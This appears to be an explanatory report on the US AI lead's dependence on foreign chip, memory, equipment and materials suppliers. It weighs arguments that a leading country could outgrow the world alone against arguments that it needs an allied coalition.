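# Dependence of a leading AI power on allies and foreign supply chains

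## What an AI leader buys from other countries

The United States leads the world in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. American companies train those models and design most of the chips that run them, and most of the data centers that house the chips are in the United States. But most of the hardware comes from other countries. A Taiwanese company manufactures the processors, using machines that a Dutch company builds, and two South Korean companies supply most of the memory.

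Could an AI leader turn its lead into lasting economic or military power if its foreign partners stopped cooperating? The leader is the country whose companies have the most capable models. In December 2026 that is the United States, but most of the reasoning would apply to any other country in the same position.

### From design to data center

Work on an AI chip usually starts in the United States, where the four leading designers are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Their engineers lay out the circuits with electronic design automation software, most of it American. The companies then send the finished design to a foundry, which manufactures chips for other companies.

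For nearly all advanced AI chips, that foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. It builds the circuits layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer. To print the finest layers, TSMC shines extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light in the shape of the circuit onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV machines, and the World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* describes two of its suppliers, the German companies Zeiss (optics) and Trumpf (lasers), as irreplaceable. According to the same article, Japan has a near monopoly in specialty chemicals. An American AI company depends on ASML and Japanese chemical makers through TSMC, even if it never buys anything from them directly.

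Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chip production vary widely. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips at roughly 90 percent. Insurance Journal (2026) gives Taiwan 62 percent of the most advanced logic chips, which calculate rather than store data. The two sources probably define "most advanced" differently, and the first figure is for TSMC alone rather than all of Taiwan. The higher figure is the better guide for AI chips. TSMC also runs a factory in Arizona, but its newest processes remain in Taiwan.

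AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit right beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea hold about 85 percent of the HBM market and the American company Micron holds the rest, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a 2026 study of the AI supply chain. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) that HBM made up about two thirds of the component cost of the four designers' chips by the end of 2025. South Korea therefore probably accounts for more of a typical AI chip's cost than Taiwan does, although cost is a poor measure of how hard a supplier is to replace.

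Advanced packaging joins a chip's processor and memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Nearly every major AI chip uses CoWoS because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections.

Other companies then build the packaged chips into servers, often in Taiwan and Mexico. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026) reports that Taiwan's exports of servers, graphics cards and related parts to the United States reached about 14 percent of Taiwan's GDP in the second quarter of 2025. Taiwan therefore also has a great deal to lose from a break in trade with the United States.

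Finally, the servers need a building, a power supply and funding, and the leader is not self-sufficient here either. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) note in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that most of the large transformers that connect such sites to the grid are imported. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that capital spending at five big American technology companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. Once spending exceeds cash flow, the companies have to draw on savings or on outside investors, some of them foreign.

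Some of the foreign suppliers are unfriendly. Rhodium Group counts China as the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical materials. China also produces about 79 percent of the world's germanium, which goes into the fiber-optic cables that link AI servers. In 2023 the Chinese government restricted germanium exports in response to American chip controls.

| Step | Main country | Rough share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
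| Refining critical materials | China | Largest refiner of 19 out of 20 | Rhodium Group |
| Designing AI chips | United States | Four American designers use 80–85% of CoWoS packaging | Epoch AI |
| EUV machines | Netherlands, with German optics and lasers | 100% | World Economic Forum |
| Specialty chemicals | Japan | Near monopoly | World Economic Forum |
| Making the most advanced chips | Taiwan | About 90% (TSMC) | CNAS |
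| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | About 85% | Rhodium Group |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | Nearly every major AI chip | CNAS |
| Server assembly | Taiwan, Mexico | Unclear: trade codes mix AI and other hardware | de Soyres and colleagues |
| Hosting the chips | United States | About 75% | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |

### Where the computing power ends up

The supply chain crosses at least half a dozen countries, but most of its output goes to the United States. In 2025 the United States hosted 74 percent of the world's advanced AI compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models), compared with 14 percent for China and 4.8 percent for the European Union, according to Haag's Federal Reserve note *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (2025).

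These numbers look better supported than they are because many policy papers repeat them. Most of the citations appear to go back to a single dataset of about 500 large computer clusters, which was used in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The dataset covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, and Epoch AI has since retired it. Haag also calls the Chinese figures unreliable, because China conceals much of its capacity and smuggled chips go uncounted.

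Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a second estimate, made by a different method. An October 2026 analysis of customs records and domestic production found that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share looks solid, but the Chinese share is uncertain by several percentage points.

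These figures count chips by location, not by who owns or uses them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and some of that is outside the United States. An American company controls what runs on its servers in the United Arab Emirates, for example, but the Emirati government can tax the site, inspect it or, as a last resort, shut it down.

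### Installed chips and new chips

A foreign supplier such as TSMC could stop shipping new processors to a country, but it could not take back the ones it had already delivered. Those would keep working in the country's data centers even if no more arrived.

The world's AI chips together had more computing power than 15 million Nvidia H100s, according to an Epoch AI count that The Decoder reported in January 2026 in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The H100, a 2023 chip, is the usual unit of comparison. Data center operators replace chips and servers every three to six years, so a stock like this does not disappear quickly.

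But the world's stock of AI computing power is growing so fast that much of it is always new. Epoch AI estimates that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If that rate holds, the total will grow at about the same rate, and roughly 60 percent of it will be less than a year old at any moment.

Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute today and expects to have 250 in one year and 625 in two, but then all deliveries stop. It still has about 100 units, less a few breakdowns, and can keep doing everything it does now. But it has only 40 percent of the compute it planned to have after one year, and 16 percent after two. How serious this is depends on what the leader needs the compute for and whether its rivals have lost their supply too. The leader keeps its advantage if everyone's deliveries stop, but rivals can catch up if only the leader's do.

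The installed stock of chips would keep growing for a while after a cutoff, because chips already delivered take time to install in a working data center. But nobody could quickly move production elsewhere, since CNAS estimates that a new chip factory takes two to four years to build. American companies were already short of chips in 2026, even with every supplier cooperating.

### Inputs, political cooperation and customers

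Hardware is the most visible thing a leader gets from abroad, but people who say the United States "needs its allies" in AI often mean something else. It helps to separate three kinds of dependence, because evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

Dependence on inputs covers the chips, chipmaking machines, raw materials, power equipment, energy and money that go into AI. The question is whether the leader could find a substitute for each, and how soon.

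An AI leader depends on political cooperation when it needs other governments to do or allow something. Export controls are the clearest case. The United States forbids the sale of the best chips and chipmaking tools to China, but several of the most important tools are Dutch or Japanese, and an American ban achieves little if a Chinese factory can buy the same kind of machine from Tokyo Electron. *Supply chain* (Brackett 2026), an Atlantic Council brief, lists allies' willingness to adopt parallel restrictions among the conditions the controls depend on. The United States can also pressure allies instead of asking them. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would use the reach of American law to make the Netherlands and Japan stop servicing controlled machines in China, but the Dutch and Japanese governments would still have to enforce it. Cooperation also includes the use of allied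 territory for military bases and for data centers that the leader cannot or will not build at home. Pax Silica, a State Department initiative, tries to organize some of this cooperation around chips and critical minerals.

An AI leader depends on foreign customers to help pay for its models and data centers, and its technology gains influence when the rest of the world builds on it. Muhaj and Kennedy (2026), in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, argue that the United States could build the most advanced AI in the world and still lose the global market. Making every chip in the United States would not resolve this concern.

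A country can matter in one of these ways and hardly at all in another. South Korea could keep selling memory chips to American companies while refusing to join new controls on China. India makes few of the inputs but could become one of the largest markets.

### The frontier-first strategy

How much the leader's purchases from other countries matter depends on its strategy. A frontier-first strategy puts being first to build the most capable AI ahead of selling AI widely abroad. Its premise is that whoever first reaches transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most human work including research, will be able to settle questions of markets, alliances and standards afterwards.

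The argument for the premise is roughly that AI capable of AI research speeds up the development of its successors, so a small lead grows into a large one. On this view, rivals cannot copy the results fast enough to keep up, and the leader converts its advantage into economic and military power before anyone can respond. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this end point a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

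Many of the available descriptions of this view come from its critics. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* calls it the dominant narrative in Washington's AI policy circles, and Rhodium Group describes a belief there that the United States can "lock in" its advantage. A JPMorganChase report is more neutral, saying that the United States is betting on frontier capability and China increasingly on cheap, good-enough AI in wide use. No government follows either approach exclusively. The American government also runs a program to promote AI exports, and Chinese labs still pursue frontier capability.

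The premise could be true or false for reasons unrelated to supply chains. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) ask whether progress will accelerate toward superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier or planning to imitate later. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds. A frontier-first strategy looks best in the worlds where progress accelerates and copying is hard. If progress levels off or copying is easy, the leader will have neglected its markets for a lead that soon disappears.

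Dependence on other countries is an objection to the strategy even if the first country to reach transformative AI would gain a decisive advantage. If getting there takes several more years of new chips, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands each have some influence over whether the leader succeeds. They would also have a motive to use that influence, since the leader would gain a decisive advantage over them too. After the breakthrough, the leader may still need foreign factories, materials and buyers to turn its software into wealth and power.

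A defender of the strategy could reply that the leader only needs enough compute for long enough, and already has three quarters of the installed chips. It also only has to be better placed than its rival, not fully self-sufficient. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the American one. Over a longer period, however, China may well be better placed. Rhodium Group considers it the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across the whole supply chain. Whether this defense holds therefore depends largely on how soon transformative AI arrives and how much new hardware it takes to develop and use it.

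## The case that a leader can act without partners

Hardly anyone argues outright that the United States could drop its allies and still profit from its lead in AI. More often, people argue that being first would be decisive and take the supply of chips for granted. For example, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, the Trump administration's 2025 action plan, "Winning the AI Race", holds that whichever country dominates AI will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages. A few writers ask whether one country could pull away from all the others by itself, and their arguments are a better test of whether a leader needs partners.

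### When being first is decisive

In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Jake Sullivan, US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the US government, describe eight possible worlds. A decisive lead lasts in only two, where rivals find breakthroughs hard to copy and AI reaches superintelligence, meaning that it far outpaces humans and can improve itself. If China is racing too, Washington might have to consider a second Manhattan Project, with public money and military-style secrecy. If it is not, the United States would almost certainly lead alone.

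Being first is worth less in the other six worlds. If superintelligence is possible but easy to copy, the leader gets only a brief window, which it could still use to try to stop others from following. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, which is critical of "breakaway dominance", similarly argues that the strategy works only if there is a breakthrough its owner can defend, and there may not be one.

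Even the two favorable worlds involve partners. If both countries are racing, Sullivan and Feldman would put stricter export controls on every layer of the chip supply chain, and they call coordination with allies "essential" to stop China from getting around the controls. They also think the model itself may be easy to copy, and that the hardware, infrastructure and skilled people behind it are harder to replicate. Much of that hardware is foreign, so other governments' refusal to sell to a rival is one of the things that keeps it from catching up.

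*2028* (2026), by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, describes two scenarios for the year in its title, by which time the company expects transformative AI to have arrived. In the first, the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, so China doesn't get the capabilities that American labs release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Chinese labs are a few months behind and are winning foreign customers on price. The scenarios differ mainly in what Washington does in the meantime. The good outcome requires it to close loopholes in the export controls, promote American AI abroad and stop Chinese labs from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation.

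Neither scenario includes a supplier that hesitates. Anthropic credits the current lead in compute to TSMC, Samsung and ASML as well as to Nvidia, AMD and Micron. In the good scenario, the lead grows because "US and allied chipmaking capacity" comes online. Anthropic also cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, so Taiwan deserves as much credit for that gap as the United States. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs it wants to restrict, which is a reason for some caution about its policy advice, but not about its description of who makes the hardware.

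Anthropic argues that a commanding lead makes the United States a more desirable ally, so its coalition grows, and the larger coalition extends the lead. That could happen, but Sullivan and Feldman expect a world with one superintelligent power to make many other countries uneasy. They think Washington would have to work to earn trust, as it did after 1945, in harder conditions. Anthropic doesn't consider that allies might respond to a widening American lead by hedging instead of moving closer.

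### How a larger economy pulls away

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the research group Forethought, considers whether one country could manage alone in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative. He looks for an economic alternative to the more obvious military route to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. In his version, the leader grows until everyone else is negligible by comparison, without attacking anybody or breaking international norms.

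Under ordinary exponential growth this cannot happen. If two economies both grow at 3 percent a year, the larger one stays the same number of times larger forever. Davidson's argument is that advanced AI would change the kind of growth. Today a country can invest its output in more machines but cannot quickly produce more workers. Once AI and robots can do people's work, it can invest output in more labor, which produces more output, which pays for still more labor. The growth rate itself then rises as the economy gets larger. He models this with the equation

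Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The equation implies that an economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output. An economy twice as large therefore grows twice as fast, and the gap widens at an increasing rate.

Suppose the leader starts with an output of 100 and a growth rate of 3 percent, which makes k equal to 0.0003. A second country starts with an output of 50, so it grows at 1.5 percent.

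| Years | Leader's output | Second country's output | Leader is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 20 | 250 | 71 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 91 | 11 |
| 33 | 10,000 | 99 | 101 |

A few months later the leader's output becomes infinite, so the equation cannot hold for long. Davidson's argument needs only a period of very fast growth, and he gives a more realistic version of it in which the leader's economy starts 50 percent larger than its rival's. At today's growth rate of about 3 percent, the rival needs 14 years to reach the leader's present size. If both then follow the same accelerating path, the rival stays 14 years behind. Once output doubles every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times the size of the rival's.

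Incomes have diverged like this before, more slowly. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from a philanthropic funder, notes that income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. New technology reached Mali late, and the delay left it further behind as British growth sped up. The paper applies the same reasoning to AI, assuming that poor countries automate ten years after rich ones and that growth in a fully automated economy reaches 18 percent a year. Under those assumptions, average income in the developing world after 25 years is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay.

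All of this depends on very fast growth, which most economists do not expect. In one RAND simulation, AI agents that can act on their own and copy themselves add 3.8 percentage points to growth. Added to Davidson's 3 percent, that would double output about every ten years. A 14-year head start would then leave the leader about two and a half times as large as its rival, which is a very strong position but far from domination.

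### Trade, and the need for half of world output

If size determines growth, a group of countries that trade freely grows like a single large economy. This is Davidson's first objection to his own argument. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, the remaining 75 percent could form a bloc, which would outgrow the United States according to the equation. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can stop trading with everyone else without being outgrown.

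He thinks the United States could come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 percent to 8 percent. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now 1 to 3. If American output rose eightfold and everyone else's stayed the same, the ratio would be 8 to 3, and the United States would produce about 73 percent of the total. By the same calculation, China would reach two thirds.

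The comparison with Britain is weak. Britain took four centuries to grow from 1 percent to 8 percent of world production, and it could still trade with the other 92 percent. A country that starts at 25 percent and aims for 73 has to get most of the world's production onto its own territory before other countries have the same AI.

The other way to pass half of world output is to bring allies along. Davidson adds up the United States (25 percent), the EU (15), Japan (4), Britain (3), Canada (2) and Australia (1.5) and gets just over half. South Korea and Taiwan, which he leaves out, would add a couple of points. On today's figures, this route depends on almost every major ally, and the bloc would lose its majority if Japan alone stayed out.

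Davidson doubts that the United States could instead bargain its way from 25 percent of world output to a majority through a series of trade deals. A country gets good terms when it can credibly threaten to refuse to trade, but if a country with a quarter of world output did refuse, its share would shrink. He adds that a century of trade has not given the United States a majority.

### What a break would cost each side

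The second objection, which bears most directly on supply chains, is that the growth equation treats output as a single quantity, as if a billion dollars of haircuts could replace a billion dollars of lithography machines. Davidson accepts that no country makes everything it needs, and that a United States cut off from the Netherlands would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips.

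Davidson still does not find the objection convincing. Suppose the United States already produces more than half of world output when trade stops, and every country's output falls to a third of its previous level. The United States would still produce more than half and still be on course to outgrow the rest of the world. It could accept the loss, which would be brief if economies were doubling every year or faster. It could use the threat of a break in trade to get a deal that preserves its lead, and so avoid the break. Or it could decouple gradually, replacing foreign suppliers one by one, so that its output grows more slowly for a while but never falls. Davidson finds this last option especially plausible.

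This argument is weakest in assuming that both sides would lose the same proportion of their output. Suppose the leader produces 60 units and the rest of the world 40. If both fall to a third, the leader has 20 and the rest about 13, so the leader keeps its 60 percent share. But if the leader's output falls to a third and the rest's only to a half, each side has 20. The leader has then lost its advantage, and threatening to walk away no longer gives it much leverage.

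A leader keeps more than half of world output only if its losses, relative to everyone else's, are smaller than its original advantage. With 60 percent of output, it starts with 1.5 times as much as the rest of the world combined, so if its output falls threefold, it keeps its majority only if the rest of the world's output falls more than twofold. With 73 percent, the ratio is about 2.7, and the leader can absorb a much larger proportional loss than its rivals. With 55 percent, the ratio is 1.2, so the leader can lose only slightly more than they do. Davidson's reply works for a leader that is already far ahead, or for one that would lose about as much as everyone else.

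It is not obvious which side would lose more. The leader could withdraw its AI services overnight, while the chips already in its data centers would keep running. If the rest of the world relied on American AI for much of its work, its output might collapse first. But the rest of the world would keep the factories that make new chips and could supply them to the second-best AI developer. The rest of the world would also have to stay united, because the arithmetic treats China, Europe, Japan and everyone else as one economy with free internal trade. If they split up, each would be easier to outgrow.

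The date of the break matters as much as its size. In Davidson's equation the growth rate falls along with output, so an economy that drops to a third of its size also grows at a third of its former rate. The number of years it needs to recover is two divided by the old growth rate, which is two years for an economy that was growing at 100 percent a year and 67 years for one that was growing at 3 percent. This is too pessimistic for ordinary growth, because a country can rebuild a missing industry faster than its whole economy grows, but the faster-growing economy would still recover much sooner. Davidson's "few weeks of slower growth" describes a break that comes after AI has already transformed the economy. In December 2026 the United States is still on the way there, with about a quarter of world output, so his argument does little to show that it could cope if its suppliers stopped delivering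 now.

### Keeping the technology at home

Davidson takes most seriously the objection that other countries can copy the leader. The leader has to discover each new technology, while a country behind it can start from a finished product, a published result or a stolen file. Japan, South Korea and China all grew faster than the United States for decades by copying in this way. In AI, he mentions the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose developers copied and improved on American training methods. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, made similar systems easier to build, because it included a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power on a question. Buyers can also take apart a robot or a chip to learn how it works.

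To outgrow the world, the leader's government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales abroad. This would make the country poorer in the short run in exchange for a larger share of a smaller world economy. Davidson thinks the American government is too uncoordinated to do that, and that many Americans would dislike shutting out other democracies to gain dominance. American companies would also have strong reasons to use their AI in foreign factories, which would spread the technology further.

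According to *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a developer that hoards its innovations has sole use of them, but it gives up the income from selling them and may lose to competitors that sell theirs.

Washington has shown some willingness to hold technology back. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* describes several cases from 2026. An executive order gave the US government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before their public release. The administration also used export control powers in a dispute with Anthropic, effectively cutting off global access to the company's Claude Fable 5 model. In late May, a handful of American firms had a two-month head start in using the most capable model. So the government can restrict access quickly, but two months is far less than the years of sustained restriction that Davidson's argument requires. These measures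 also covered the use of a few models, not the flow of ideas, people and products.

Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading, and he is unsure whether it would make one. He describes two ways it might. A small group could seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI to enforce the restrictions, or the United States and its allies could extend their export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries together. He considers the second route, which depends on partners, more likely.

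Davidson's last objection is that a coalition might not hold together. If countries with 51 percent of world output can abandon the rest, a majority within that group can later abandon its own partners. Allies who foresee this might refuse to join. He answers that a shared ideology might hold the group together, or that its members might use AI to make binding promises to one another. A single country avoids the problem because its government can stop regions from breaking away. A promise to a smaller ally would have to be very convincing, since the leader would need that ally less every year.

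He also gives an argument that does not depend on accelerating growth. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country with a temporary lead could claim much of the rest by getting into space first. If each country claimed resources in proportion to its output, the claims could make an existing imbalance permanent, though they would not create a dominant power.

A country that outgrew the rest of the world economically might still not dominate it. Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the Carnegie study on a compute coalition, objected to Davidson that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. A large enough technological lead might eventually allow a country to disarm its rivals,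 but economic growth alone does not give it that ability.

### What a long head start is worth

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, thinks Davidson concedes too much. He had argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a leader could gain a decisive advantage even if AI progress is gradual. In a public exchange with Davidson, he went further, saying that even a small country could easily outgrow the rest of the world if it had a long enough head start while AI was rapidly improving itself, and if other countries neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong embargo. He said a head start of years would certainly be enough, and months might be. He was not sure an embargo would work, since that depends on how much industry and raw material a country needs to build its first self-sustaining robot economy.

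Kokotajlo's main reason is that rivals would copy the leader's technology at human speed. If AI makes the leader's research 100 times faster, a foreign engineering team would still need months or years to take a new product apart and learn to make it, and by then the product would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder, because AI systems would hold most of the secrets, leaving few people to recruit. Six months of research at 100 times the normal speed produces 50 years of progress, and he thinks a 20-year lead in military technology has arguably been decisive in the past century.

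Davidson replied that foreign engineers would have AI too, either their own or rented from an American company, so copying would also speed up. Kokotajlo accepted that this would close most of the gap if their AI were equally good, but he doubted it would be. By his estimate, AI that is six months behind at that stage would be far slower at research, perhaps by a factor of 100. The two probably disagree mainly about how good the second-best AI would be at the critical moment.

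Kokotajlo imagined Israel six months ahead in AI with 5 percent of the world's compute, while the United States had more than ten times as much. He then withdrew the example because the United States would probably use its additional hardware to catch up quickly. A software lead is therefore safe only if rivals do not have far more chips. The United States has most of the installed chips today, but foreign factories made nearly all of them.

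Davidson also pointed out that if the lead is only six months, a company like ASML can refuse the leader's terms and wait to do business with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent buyer would get around this, for example by buying ASML or luring away its suppliers and staff. Davidson expected that to take many months, although he agreed that ASML would lose its leverage if the leader could keep everyone else from catching up for years.

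The one attempt to quantify such arguments is *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report that simulated two competing blocs over 20 years. One bloc starts 3 to 24 months ahead in AI quality, AI adoption and hardware. Better AI then leads to wider adoption, wider adoption improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions. In about half of the runs, the leader ended up at least 100 times richer than the follower. In about a fifth, the gap closed. In the rest, the gap kept widening, but after 20 years the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average.

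These shares are not probabilities. The most important assumption is whether a lead in AI technology is self-reinforcing. Sytsma sampled the strength of this effect uniformly from a range, and a lead is self-reinforcing at about five eighths of the values in that range. Unsurprisingly, 96 percent of the 100-fold gaps came from runs that used those values.

Sytsma also let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer, with a package of measures that included restrictions on advanced chips and supply chains. At medium strength, the package prevented a 100-fold gap in only 6 percent of cases if the leader's technology was improving itself, compared with 68 percent if it was not. This supports Kokotajlo's view that an embargo may come too late once AI is improving itself, and it suggests that suppliers who want to use their leverage should do so early.

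But Sytsma's leader is better protected than the United States. Both blocs in the model produce one all-purpose good and build hardware out of their own income, so neither depends on a part that only the other can make. The medium package also cuts by only a fifth the rate at which the leader turns income into hardware. If TSMC and ASML stopped all deliveries, the loss would be much larger, at least until the leader found replacements. Sytsma also doesn't model how alliances form. The results apply better to a self-sufficient leader facing a determined rival than to one whose suppliers turn against it.

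### Bringing production home

A milder version of the case is that the leader depends on other countries today but can end this dependence by moving production home. This is Davidson's gradual decoupling, started early. The United States is already trying it, most visibly with TSMC's factories in Arizona. The argument works as long as suppliers keep delivering until the new factories are ready, even if AI does not cause an economic explosion and a break in trade would not hurt everyone equally.

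AI might speed up the move. Kokotajlo expects a leader with superintelligence to convert existing industry, much as governments switched car plants to weapons production in wartime. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* describes superintelligent systems controlling robots that weld, screw and build. It also describes an intermediate stage in which AI coaches unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones. But converting car plants to make robots is very different from making EUV optics, and coached workers would help most in the industries where the leader depends least on others.

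The leader may not have time to replace imported chips with its own. CNAS estimates that a new chip factory takes two to four years to build, so one begun in December 2026 would open between late 2028 and late 2030. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. If that is right, most of the new factories will open too late to help the leader develop it, and the leader will have to rely on imported chips. If transformative AI takes until the mid-2030s, the leader will have time to build much more at home, but it will have to keep its suppliers' cooperation and its lead over China for almost a decade.

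The leader would also need its suppliers' help to replace them. TSMC is building the Arizona factories itself, with ASML's machines, and it has kept its newest processes in Taiwan. If the leader said it planned to stop relying on its partners, they would have good reason to keep holding back their newest technology.

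## The case that a leader needs a coalition

A leader that cannot quickly replace its partners can try to work with them more closely. Many American writers on AI policy recommend this, for two reasons. The supply argument is that the United States needs inputs from its allies to build AI, such as chips, electricity and money. The market argument is that it needs foreign customers, because lasting influence comes from having the rest of the world run on American AI.

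### Allied scale

The supply version draws on a broader argument about China. In a 2025 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Kurt Campbell, a former Deputy Secretary of State, and Rush Doshi, who worked on China at the National Security Council under President Biden, called on the United States to build "allied scale" by pooling its economic, technological and military capacity with that of its partners. They say a country has scale when it turns its size into an advantage, for example when its companies use a large home market to lower their costs and then undersell competitors abroad.

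Campbell and Doshi's main historical example is Britain, which industrialized first. As Doshi told the podcast ChinaTalk, British methods spread to Germany and the United States, which applied them in larger economies and pushed Britain out of key markets. Britain's share of global manufacturing fell by half between 1870 and 1910. Campbell and Doshi use this decline as evidence that a larger rival takes over once it has copied the technology, while Davidson uses Britain's earlier rise as evidence that one country can pull far ahead of the others.

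Doshi thinks, in *Balancing a Bigger China*, that the American position today is closer to Britain's in 1900 than to America's own in 1945. China's economy is 25 to 30 percent larger than the American one after adjusting for differences in prices, and its manufacturing capacity is twice as large. But the United States, the European Union and nine other partners, including India, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, together have more than twice China's GDP by the same measure. They also have about half of global manufacturing, compared with China's third.

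But those economies do not act as one. In a 2026 speech, Doshi conceded that the advantage is "entirely theoretical", according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *To Counter China's Scale, the U.S. Must Build Allied Scale*. To make it real, he proposed that allies invest in American industry in exchange for access to American technology and the American market. For example, Japanese and South Korean companies would help build American ships, and Taiwanese companies would build more chip factories in the United States. The United States and its allies would also share a tariff wall against Chinese overproduction and respond together if China used trade to coerce one of them.

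Doshi's proposal is as awkward for Taiwan as the plan to bring production home, because both would make the United States less dependent on Taiwanese factories. The main difference is that Doshi wants to offer the allies something in return.

### What allies would add to American AI

Phillips-Robins and colleagues apply the idea of allied scale to data centers. They argue that the United States "cannot build the AI future alone" and that its allies could make up for American limits in four ways.

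- **Geography:** Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has wind and a cool climate, and Australia has sun. A network spread over several countries is also harder to disable.
- **Politics:** Legislators in several American states have proposed bills to block new data centers. Opposition might be milder if no single country had to host most of them.
- **Electricity:** China generates more than twice as much as the United States, but a coalition that included India would be well ahead of China.
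- **Capital:** The buildout will cost trillions of dollars over the coming decade. Norway's government pension fund alone is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund.

Some customers will also want computing power nearby. Privacy laws in many countries require companies to process certain data domestically, and a data center on another continent may respond too slowly for a self-driving car or factory robot. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a loose coalition, without a formal organization or agreement on every question of AI policy. They warn that other countries will form their own groups if Washington doesn't lead one. France and the United Arab Emirates, for instance, are already pursuing a joint data center venture worth more than $30 billion.

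This is a good argument that one country cannot build data centers for the whole world. But a frontier-first strategist could accept nearly all of it, because a country can train the most capable model without serving every foreign customer. Allied sites may also come too late to help. By the Carnegie study's own estimates, large data centers take longer to get running in Britain, Germany and South Korea than in the United States. The supply chain is the hardest part of the argument for such a strategist to dismiss, because the allies have capabilities, above all in chipmaking, that American investment could not quickly replicate.

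### Eight layers of technology

Rhodium Group tries to measure how much the allies contribute. It divides the technology that AI needs into eight layers, from raw materials to finished applications, and scores China and the "G7+" in each layer from 0 (dependent) to 4 (dominant). The G7+ is its name for the G7 and EU countries plus South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

The scores come mainly from shares of world supply, though in a few cases the index also counts market size or technical ability. In Rhodium Group's worked example, a product's score is the share times four, so the G7+ gets 4.0 for its 100 percent of lithography machines and 3.3 for its 83 percent of etching tools. Rhodium Group averages product scores into sublayer scores, and sublayer scores into layer scores. In semiconductors, the G7+ scores 3.5 for manufacturing equipment, 3.7 for materials, 2.0 for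 older types of chips, 3.6 for leading-edge chips and 3.1 for memory, which average to 3.2.

| Layer | United States | Other G7+ | G7+ total | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Networks and cables | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
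| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 0.8 |

The United States averages about 1.3 across all eight layers, China 1.7 and the G7+ as a whole 2.2. So the United States alone trails China, but it leads when its partners are included. The partners contribute most in semiconductors, networks and devices. They contribute almost nothing in cloud infrastructure, models or applications, where they depend on the United States.

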